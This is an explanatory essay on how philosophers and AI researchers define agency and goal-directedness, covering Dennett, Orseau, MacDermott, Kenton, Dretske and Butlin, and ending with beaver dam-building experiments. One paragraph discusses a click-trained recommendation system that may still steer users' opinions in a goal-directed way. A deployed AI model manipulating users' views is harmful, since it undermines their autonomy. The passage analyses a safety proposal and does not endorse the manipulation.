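The definition requires the system to respond rationally in every context the model allows, not only the actual one. But if U is constant, every policy belongs to R(c), so any system meets the requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues admit that their definition therefore covers every variable in every model. They add that treating a variable as the maximiser of a constant makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. So they define a *non-trivial* agent as one for which at least two contexts produce different relations between inputs and outputs.

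By this standard, an ordinary thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees is not a non-trivial agent, because its rule is the same in every context. Its output varies with the temperature, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on below 20 degrees and make a cold room colder. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that grouping such systems does not produce a non-trivial agent. If every part has a fixed rule, as in a building full of these thermostats, a coarser model that treats the parts as one unit cannot turn that unit into a non-trivial agent, provided the model keeps every distinction among the unit's inputs and meets some technical conditions.

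However, the condition excludes the thermostat because its rule is fixed, and still allows constant utility functions. Suppose damp air rusts the thermostat's spring, so that in a humid climate it switches on at 17 degrees instead of 20. Its rule now differs between two contexts, and both rules are best responses under a constant utility function, so the rusting thermostat counts as a non-trivial agent. Banning constant functions would not help, since a function that gives 1 whenever the heater follows the rusting thermostat's schedule, and 0 otherwise, fits equally well. The condition seems to need a further requirement that the rule change *because* the effects of the action have changed, which is the idea behind the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

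### The intentional stance

Dennett proposed judging goals by whether they help someone predict a system, rather than by whether they fit it. He distinguished three ways of predicting. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's material. In the design stance, we use what the system is built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We take the intentional stance when we expect a chess program to save its queen because a rational player who wanted to win would do so. On this view, describing a system as an agent is justified to the extent that it helps with prediction. This rules out both trivial functions, because neither helps anyone predict behaviour.

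*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on Dennett's. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat can be described by a mechanical rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). These are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although the network only reacts to the board and can choose strong moves without searching ahead, "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

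The stance doesn't define "useful" precisely, and usefulness depends on who is predicting and what other methods they have. A being that could calculate the motion of every atom could predict behaviour without attributing goals to anything, while a child who has never seen the inside of a thermostat may need to attribute goals to even the simplest machines.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues replace the human observer with a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probability and then apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

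$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average over the devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on what was in front of it and its last move. With 24 possible situations and four moves in each, there are more than 100 trillion possible devices. An agent wanted to reach one of the four balloons by the shortest route, but made mistakes at an unknown rate. The table converts the results into odds.

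| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Changed target midway, agents limited to one goal | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, agents allowed to change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
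| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The evidence for agency was stronger for the triangle that took a long detour than for the one that went straight to its balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there by accident. The odds therefore measure the strength of the evidence, not the degree of agency or the efficiency of the path. Neither the agent hypothesis nor the device hypothesis explains the random path well, but the calculation assumes that one of them must be right, so it favours the device by default.

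The path with a change of target is more worrying. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, but the result switched from near-certainty in one direction to near-certainty in the other because the researchers had enlarged the set of possible agents. Enlarging it was reasonable, since people often change their minds. But anyone who quotes the odds should also say which agents and devices were considered.

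A smaller example makes this easier to see. A robot stands on a line, and a light comes on at random to its left or right. The robot moves toward the light ten times out of ten. A device that flips a coin gives these moves a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want to approach the light or to avoid it, and makes the wrong move 10 per cent of the time. The probability of the ten moves is then

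$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^{10} \approx 0.174$$

With equal priors, the odds are about 179 to 1 that the robot is an agent.

The coin-flipper is a weak alternative, though. A device with the rule "if the light is on the left, go left; if it is on the right, go right" and the same 10 per cent error rate gives the ten moves a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, which is twice the agent's figure. The agent does worse only because half of its prior probability went to the goal of avoiding the light. If the observer also considers devices that move away from the light, always go left or always go right, and gives all four rules equal weight, the device's average falls to about 0.087, half the agent's figure. If the observer considers only the devices that move toward or away from the light, the two hypotheses give the moves the same probability.

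None of these adjustments has anything to do with the robot. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence usually outweighs the priors eventually. But here both hypotheses, a light-seeking agent and a light-following device, predict the same moves, so a thousand more moves toward the light would not change the odds.

Orseau and colleagues consider a more principled prior, which gives less weight to hypotheses that take a longer computer program to describe. But a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding code for the planner. The length of that extra code is fixed, which limits how far the evidence can ever favour the agent. The researchers therefore suggest a prior that also penalises devices for long computing times. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may now look like an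 agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on complicated goals. This correction may be sensible, but it shows how much the line between agents and devices depends on the prior.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the contest with devices and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance does. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not. To predict its move d when the cheese is at s, they use

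$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more often. For any given rate of success, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it adds no further assumptions about the mouse. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting β assigns to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random choice.

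For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is log 2, which makes the predicted rate 80 per cent as well. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are equally predictable from the utility function. Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

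Under a constant utility function, every policy does equally well, so the formula reduces to random choice and the score is 0. This rules out the first trivial function more neatly than the condition of Jørgensen and colleagues. To exclude the function over histories, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and leave out the system's own actions. They concede that this step is essential, because if the utility function can depend on the actions and is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would tell us little.

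They also tested the score in a small grid world with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes blew the system off course. As they made the system's moves more random, the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to about 0.1, as expected. They then scored policies that were optimal for goal areas of different sizes. The score for the true goal was 37.8 when the goal was one square long, but between 16.8 and 21.4 when it was longer. Many more policies reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy headed for the nearest part of the large goal area, so a smaller goal predicted its moves better than the one it was optimal for. The most predictive goal is therefore not always the one a designer used, and a high score is evidence only that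 the system behaves *as if* it had that goal.

The robot's ten moves toward the light score 10 log 2, or 6.93, which is the maximum. This equals the logarithm of 1024 because the score compares the goal only with a coin-flipper. A simple light-following reflex also gets the maximum score, as does a thermostat if its rule is the single best way to keep the room at the set temperature, so the score can't show that something is more than a reflex. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept this, because they set out to measure a degree of goal-directedness, not to sort systems into agents and non-agents.

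Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure using odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it moves, its choices again make no difference. The score in the empty maze is 0, because no behaviour affects the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score. This does little damage if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A hungry mouse searching an empty maze may well be pursuing cheese, but we can't infer that from its success rate.

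Their objection about the grain of goals, or how finely goals are specified, is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each of these goals would produce the same run down the corridor. An experimenter can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for other food or feeding the mouse beforehand, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because what each should do then depends on what the other will do, and the calculations can grow exponentially.

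The score also depends on the circumstances in which the researcher observes the system. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

In each of these proposals, someone has to choose the variables, the rival hypotheses or the priors before getting an answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on choices like these, and defends this claim for each of its four conditions of agency.

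For the boundary, it borrows the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and perceives, or just another object. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the model contains. A broken thermostat that always sends out a setting of 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. Jørgensen and colleagues chose the stricter standard, which is why the thermostat failed.

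The paper calls these choices arbitrary, but its argument doesn't establish that. It shows that two plausible frames can give different verdicts on the same system, so a verdict is incomplete without its frame. There may still be good reason to choose one frame over another. A cup of coffee in a moving car is at rest relative to the car and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road. Both statements are true, but a driver working out the stopping distance has good reason to use the road. This comparison makes the thesis look more precise than it is, because physicists can convert exactly between frames, whereas the paper offers no conversion rules and leaves a formal definition of frames to later work.

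An observer who records the robot's moves but not the position of the light will see a sequence of lefts and rights that looks random, while someone who records both can predict the moves almost perfectly. The two will agree that the first frame left out something important, because including the light improves prediction, which is not a matter of taste.

A poor frame can also make a fixed system look like an agent. Suppose an observer of the fixed thermostat has a crude thermometer that reads "cold" below 22 degrees and "warm" above. In a hard winter, nearly all cold readings are below 20, so the heater is nearly always on when the reading is cold. In a mild winter, many cold readings are between 20 and 22, when the heater is off. The thermostat therefore seems to have changed its rule between the two winters, and would count as a non-trivial agent in the coarse model. A more precise thermometer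 would show that the rule hadn't changed. This is why the theorem about groups of fixed systems requires the coarser model to keep every distinction among the inputs.

Predictive success can therefore rule out some frames, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard for choosing a frame. But predictive success can't narrow the frames to one. Describing the robot as a light-seeking agent predicts its ten moves as well as describing it as a light-following device. Someone who wants to repair the robot may prefer the device description, while someone who wants to trap it may prefer the agent description. The choice then depends on the purpose, and it can still be criticised if the description serves that purpose badly.

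Some researchers have tried to leave less of the choice to the observer. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) proposes a formula for finding the boundaries of entities. It defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Half a living organism, for example, is much rarer than a whole one. Once someone has chosen the variables, the formula replaces Bohr's question about the stick with a calculation. But soap bubbles also qualify as entities, and Biehl leaves the pursuit of goals undefined, so finding a boundary this way is only a first step toward identifying an agent.

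Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness reflect how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They are right that the measures reflect fit, but the contrast with an objective property is too sharp, because anyone can check how well a stated model fits a system. They do accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions plainly.

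### What behaviour alone leaves open

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They also think it is a mistake to infer agency only from what a system does, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency and we can no longer distinguish an agent from a good imitation.

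One of their examples is a poker player who has the capacity to win but loses because of bad cards, so her losses do not show that capacity. She could still show her skill by playing another thousand hands, so the example counts against judging from a single record, not against judging from behaviour across many situations. Their other argument counts against both, because systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside. A program that looks up every move in an enormous table might play exactly like one that plans. Someone who takes the intentional stance would treat the two programs alike, but Kagan and colleagues would not.

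They propose instead to examine how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes. A Class I system scales its input up or down and adds noise, so anyone who knows the rule can work back from the output to the input. A Class II system changes its input irreversibly, but always by the same rule. In a Class III system, the system's own past activity changes the rule. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. AlphaGo's policy network, once trained, applies a fixed rule, so it would fail this condition even though people are strongly inclined to take the intentional stance towards it.

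This is meant to be an objective property of the system, but the thermostat is again hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is just one that switches fully on or fully off. By their own definitions, even the simplest on/off thermostat seems to belong in Class II, since nobody can recover the exact temperature from the fact that the heater is on. The answer also depends on whether the thermostat's "output" is the position of its switch or something finer, such as the bending of the metal strip inside it. That is a choice of variables, so the classification still depends on a frame even when we look inside the system.

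Identifying a system's goal from its internals is also difficult in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly. But the weights must contain the information in some form, because running a network on both tasks would show which one it performs well. The classifiers failed to extract that information, so a behavioural test can be the easier way to find out what a system is for.

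Ten moves in an open space also cannot show whether the robot is an agent that seeks the light or a device that turns toward it, but a test with a low wall between the robot and the light might. A robot that plans a route would go round the wall, while one that only turns toward the light would keep pushing against it.

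## Adapting to changed consequences as the test of an agent

An experimenter can test whether a robot plans a route to a light by putting a wall in its way. The experimenter could also swap the wires to the robot's wheels, so that each command to turn left turns it right. A robot with a fixed rule would then keep driving away from the light, but one that was trying to reach the light and could learn would soon reverse its commands. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

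Testing whether a system would adapt to changed consequences is a version of Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has an effect that someone might want, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices by considering only what a system actually did, and Kenton and colleagues object that this could classify the rock as an agent. To apply the adaptation test, an observer has to know what the system would have done under other conditions.

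### The mouse on the ice

The main example in Kenton and colleagues is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if not.

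A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can go right when the cheese is there, or slip left when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives 0.30, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. If someone changes the odds for the cheese to q = 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. The figures also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

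Smaller changes may have no effect. At p = 0.6, choosing right still works 58 per cent of the time, so even a perfectly rational mouse would carry on as before. An experimenter who tried only this change might wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent. A fair test must include changes large enough to make a different policy better.

### Changing an event and changing its mechanism

Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse back in the middle many times, and it learns from trial to trial until its habits settle. She then moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. The mouse goes right as usual and finds nothing. She learns very little from this, because the mouse had no way of knowing about the change. She has changed one event but not the mechanism behind it, which is the odds of finding cheese on each side.

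To change the mechanism, the experimenter has to alter the odds on every trial from then on and wait for the mouse's habits to settle again. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to test for agency. Restricting the test in this way is reasonable, because even a firm would keep its old price if it had not heard that its customers' tastes had changed. But the experimenter must make sure that the system can find out about the change. She can tell a person about it, but a mouse needs repeated trials to learn it. If a system does not adapt, she still has to work out whether it is unable to adapt or has not noticed the change.

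### How the experiment identifies decisions and goals

The procedure starts by changing one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. The mouse's policy changes when the odds for the cheese change and when the ice changes. On this evidence alone, the mouse might want the cheese or just want to stand on a particular square.

To separate the two, the experimenter cuts some of the connections. First, she hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the procedure identifies it as the goal. Next, she restores the original set-up but makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, for example by carrying it to a random square. The mouse then has no reason to adapt even to the odds for the cheese. Because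 the adaptation stops when the choice has no effect, the procedure identifies the choice as a decision.

This last step excludes the rusting thermostat. If an engineer disconnected its switch from the heater, damp air would still change its switching point, so the change is not a response to what the heater does. A system with a constant utility function doesn't count as an agent either. Kenton and colleagues assume that such a system, whose options are all equally good, will stick to one of them, so it never adapts.

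They also prove that their procedure finds every decision and goal correctly if each agent maximises expected utility after every change. The proof therefore assumes economic rationality. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also misclassify other things as decisions. The informal definition requires only adaptation, so it can disagree with a consistency test. A second grader who contradicted herself over chips and juice would presumably stop circling juice if the experimenters never handed any over. The program that spends half its budget on each good would keep paying for pears even if they never arrived. The adaptation test would therefore count the child as an agent but not the program, even though the program has a perfect consistency score.

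The proof also requires different agents to have separate goals. When a robot and the person it helps pursue the same outcome, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this mistake and hope to correct it in later work.

### Thermostats, reflexes and the creation process

An installed thermostat fails the test on its own, because it would keep its old rule if a cooler replaced the heater. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room is hot. The thermostat therefore passes when it is considered together with its creation process, the design that gave it its policy. Kenton and colleagues accept both conclusions, and consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

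Whether a system passes the test can therefore depend on its history. A rock that rolled into the pipe by accident fails, however much of its past we include. If a plumber picked the same rock from a pile, she would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and her choice together pass. This does not make the rock an agent, because the plumber does all the adapting.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training will usually not change its behavior when its actions start to have different effects, although some frozen language models can adjust to information in a prompt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

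This test matters for a proposal to make recommendation systems safer. Some researchers feared that a system rewarded for clicks would push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. They suggested rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model would make different predictions, and training would produce a different policy. The system could therefore still be influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

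Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, extended the argument to biology in an online exchange. A reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant's decision to fight.

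If we include the process that created a thing, the heart also passes the adaptation test, since it would have evolved differently if pumping had had different effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the heart as an example of something that can do its job well or badly without being an agent. Used this way, the test separates things that exist because of their effects from things that don't, such as the rock that rolled. That distinction is real, but it seems closer to the one between having and lacking a function than to the one between agents and everything else.

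Everitt suggested a class of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. He described these thoughts as half-developed, and the class would need a further condition. A thermostat that reverses its rule if the room gets colder after it switches on would cope with being connected to a cooler without any help from its designers. It would therefore count as a proper agent, although its designers had anticipated this one change and it could handle no other. Excluding it would mean deciding how many kinds of change a proper agent must be able to handle, which is a matter of degree.

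### The objection that the choice of variables decides the result

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues, in a paper MacDermott co-wrote, never define a mechanism. A model can represent the same causal relationships with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only when the model includes them. A mouse whose habits depend on where the cheese usually is has much in common with a switch that depends on the temperature. The procedure treats them differently only because someone has labelled the odds of finding cheese in each place a mechanism and the temperature an event. The goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues propose does not need this distinction between mechanisms and events.

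Everitt replied to a similar objection that repetition provides a natural division between events, which happen afresh in each round, and mechanisms, which carry over from one round to the next. The paper's example is a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each round contains two events, her choice of machine and the payout. Her policy in the second round depends on what she chose and won in the first, and her winnings depended on the machine's odds. If we leave the first round's events out of the diagram, a direct arrow remains from the odds to her policy. We can then merge the two rounds into one, in which changing the odds changes the policy.

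This works well for the mouse and the gambler, and it could work for evolution if each generation counts as a round. It works less well when a single event changes a policy. For example, a gambler who sees smoke coming from a machine will avoid it immediately, before her habits have had time to settle. Another reader raised this objection about people and other agents that can reflect on their own policies. The rounds would also have to be imaginary for the thermostat if its designers built only one model.

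Even when events and mechanisms are clearly separated, the modeller must choose which events to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of the thermometer's readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if she leaves out the correctness of the readings. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable and accept that the labels depend on which events the modeller includes.

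Everitt expected that switching to coarser variables might change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether some agency was present. He had no proof, and according to the paper, coarser variables may affect whether the procedure finds any agents. If he is right, the choice of variables affects where we locate the agent more than whether there is one. The boundary problem would still remain for the thermostat, because the question there is whether the agency belongs to the device or to its makers.

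### Dretske on when meaning explains behaviour

An observer can apply the adaptation test without looking inside a system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives some idea of what a very adaptable system's policies must contain. It considers a system that chooses optimally whatever changes someone makes to the conditions that affect its utility, which no mouse could do. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, an observer who knows how the system would choose in every case can reconstruct the causes of its utility and their probabilities. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the best choice switches, which depends on how much better one choice is than another. An enormous table of the best policy for each condition would yield the same reconstruction, so the theorem does not establish how the system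 stores this information or whether the information explains the behaviour.

Fred Dretske's theory of agency concerns that explanation. In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), he held that something that thinks and acts is an agent only if its thinking explains its acting. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates why this condition is hard to meet with the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. If neuroscience can fully explain why the arm moved, it is not clear what his desire to write a paper adds. The desire might be a brain state that causes the movement, but what it is *about* could still be irrelevant, just as a shout of "help" can start an avalanche through its loudness, whatever the word means.

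For Dretske, whether a system's output is an action depends on how an internal state came to control that output. As Butlin sets out the theory, the output is an action if the state correlates with some feature of the system's surroundings, and the system learns to produce the output in that state partly because of this correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. From then on, the sight of a pellet triggers the peck through a chain of neurons. A biologist could describe the whole chain without mentioning what any part of it means, but the state leads to pecking rather than flight because it indicated red pellets while the bird was learning. For Dretske, the state now represents the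 pellets, and this meaning helps to explain what the bird does.

### Why Dretske requires learning

Dennett objected that evolution or design might serve as well as learning. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures, and its designers connected that state to the heater because of this correlation. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside it must correlate with the season. Without the learning condition, both the thermostat and the plant would seem to be agents. Butlin finds this an unsatisfying defence of the condition on its own, and suggests that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their original form.

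The condition also makes sense for explaining an individual's behaviour. If red pellets had tasted foul, this bird would have learned to avoid them. If the gilia's internal state stopped correlating with summer, this plant would still change colour whenever the state occurred, and only its descendants might eventually differ. The correlation helps explain why plants with this connection exist, but it did not establish the connection during this plant's life.

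*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that representations can explain behaviour without learning. It considers what would happen if a sensory state carried different information but kept the same effects. If a gardener could make the gilia's internal state occur in spring, the flowers would still change colour, but at the wrong time of year. The information therefore helps to explain why the response normally succeeds. Dretske could accept this and still insist that the information does not explain why this plant responds at all.

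Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, even when they include learning. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, an algorithm compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pandas, and because of that correlation, training made the pattern produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue a goal.

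Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's answers do not affect which picture it receives next. A program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement does affect what it receives next, and has to learn to make use of this. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a better one, in proportion to the error

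$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose moving right earns 1 point and then nothing more, while moving left earns nothing at first but leads to a position where the best action is worth 10. With γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0 for moving left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for moving left therefore rises towards 9, well above the 1 point for moving right, and the program comes to choose left because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and argues that it makes the game player an agent when AlexNet is not.

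AlexNet also passes the adaptation test, at least if we include the process that created it. The test requires only that different consequences would have led to a different policy. If the engineers had labelled pandas as cats, different answers would have earned a good score, and training would have produced a different network.

### Where the two views disagree

The table applies the adaptation test and Dretske's conditions to the same cases. It adds a delivery robot that leaves the factory with a map, a destination and a program for planning routes.

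| System | Adapts by itself | Adapts with its creation process | Meets Dretske's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Spinal reflex | No | Yes | No |
| Scarlet gilia | No | Yes | No |
| Bird that learned to eat red pellets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game player, frozen after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet, frozen after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| New delivery robot with a route planner | Yes | Yes | No |

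If someone tells the delivery robot that a road has closed, it takes another route, so it can adapt from its first day. But it learned none of the connections between its internal states and its movements, because its designers set them all. It seems odd to say that it could become an agent only by learning to do something it already does well. The frozen game player raises the opposite difficulty for the adaptation test, as would an old bird that could no longer form new habits. If the bird kept eating red pellets because it had once learned that they were good, few people would say it had stopped being an agent.

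Kenton and colleagues leave open how much of a system's history to include, although the answer changes the verdict in five of the seven rows. They also do not say how long a system may take to adapt. A mouse needs a series of trials, a training algorithm may need millions, and natural selection needs many generations.

Dretske's theory leaves it unclear when learning belongs to the system itself. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the image classifier AlexNet, whose designers chose the training method but did not decide which internal pattern would stand for a panda.

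Dretske's conditions apply to one kind of behaviour at a time, and a system is an agent if it performs any actions. An ant that inherited its way of fighting could still be an agent if it had learned a route to food. Everitt's remarks about proper agents leave open whether an animal must be able to adapt everything it does or only one kind of behaviour.

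## Beavers: building by instinct and choosing by cost

An animal may adapt only some of its behaviour to its circumstances. Dam-building in beavers looks largely inherited, but biologists have used a model of costs and returns to explain how beavers choose trees. The two behaviours therefore have to be tested separately.

A beaver is clumsy on land, where wolves, bears and coyotes can catch it, but safe in deep water. It lives in a burrow in the bank or, if the bank is too low or too stony to dig, in a lodge, a dome of wood and mud. Either home has an underwater entrance, and a dam keeps the water deep enough to cover the entrance. Richard (1973), in *Le gîte du Castor du Rhône (Castor fiber)*, describes how the beaver builds. It drags each branch by its thick end, which keeps the branch from snagging and makes it easier to push into the pile. It lays branches roughly at right angles to those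 underneath and fills the gaps with mud. It uses the same movements to build dams and lodges.

### The sound of running water

The Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson ran the best-known experiments on dam building. He bottle-fed young beavers so that they would accept him and he could watch their inborn behaviour, as he explains in *My Beaver Colony* (1968). According to Mental Floss's *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, he began with four captured adults and kept some animals in an outdoor enclosure and others in a glass-walled terrarium. When he released young beavers into running water, they built dams with the same techniques as their parents.

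Wilsson then played recordings of running water through a loudspeaker. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, the beavers built over the speaker wherever he put it. When he put it inside a concrete wall, they stacked mud and sticks against the wall. Beavers in still or silent water dug burrows and built nothing. Wilsson also ran a clear pipe through their burrows to let water out silently, and in the usual telling the beavers ignored it.

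This suggests a simple rule, "where you hear running water, pile things up", and Practical Engineering's *Are Beavers Actually Good at Dams?* still describes leak repair as an automatic loop set off by the sound. But *Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski, 1992) summarises Wilsson's own, more complicated account from 1971, in which building also depends on the season, pregnancy and the presence of young. Rising water that floods the nest prompts a beaver to build a lodge, building the lodge brings on the impulse to build a dam, and the sound of flowing water strengthens that impulse.

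Another captive beaver reacted differently. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, kept one young animal with an experimental pond and separated the flow of water from its sound. The beaver did not respond systematically to changes in water level, and it avoided the sound of flowing water. Żurowski adds that it fled to a safer den and never built anything in response. One animal in an artificial pond can't show what beavers normally do, but it does show that the sound doesn't always make a beaver build.

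Żurowski's own evidence comes from beavers reintroduced to the wild in two Polish lake districts, where he recorded 27 dams at 17 sites between 1974 and 1990. Only one of these sites had audible running water before the beavers built there. One river had many noisy spots, but he never found beavers building a dam at them. The river was already more than a metre deep and had plenty of willow on its banks, so a dam would have added little. Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and that the sound may tell them that an existing dam is leaking.

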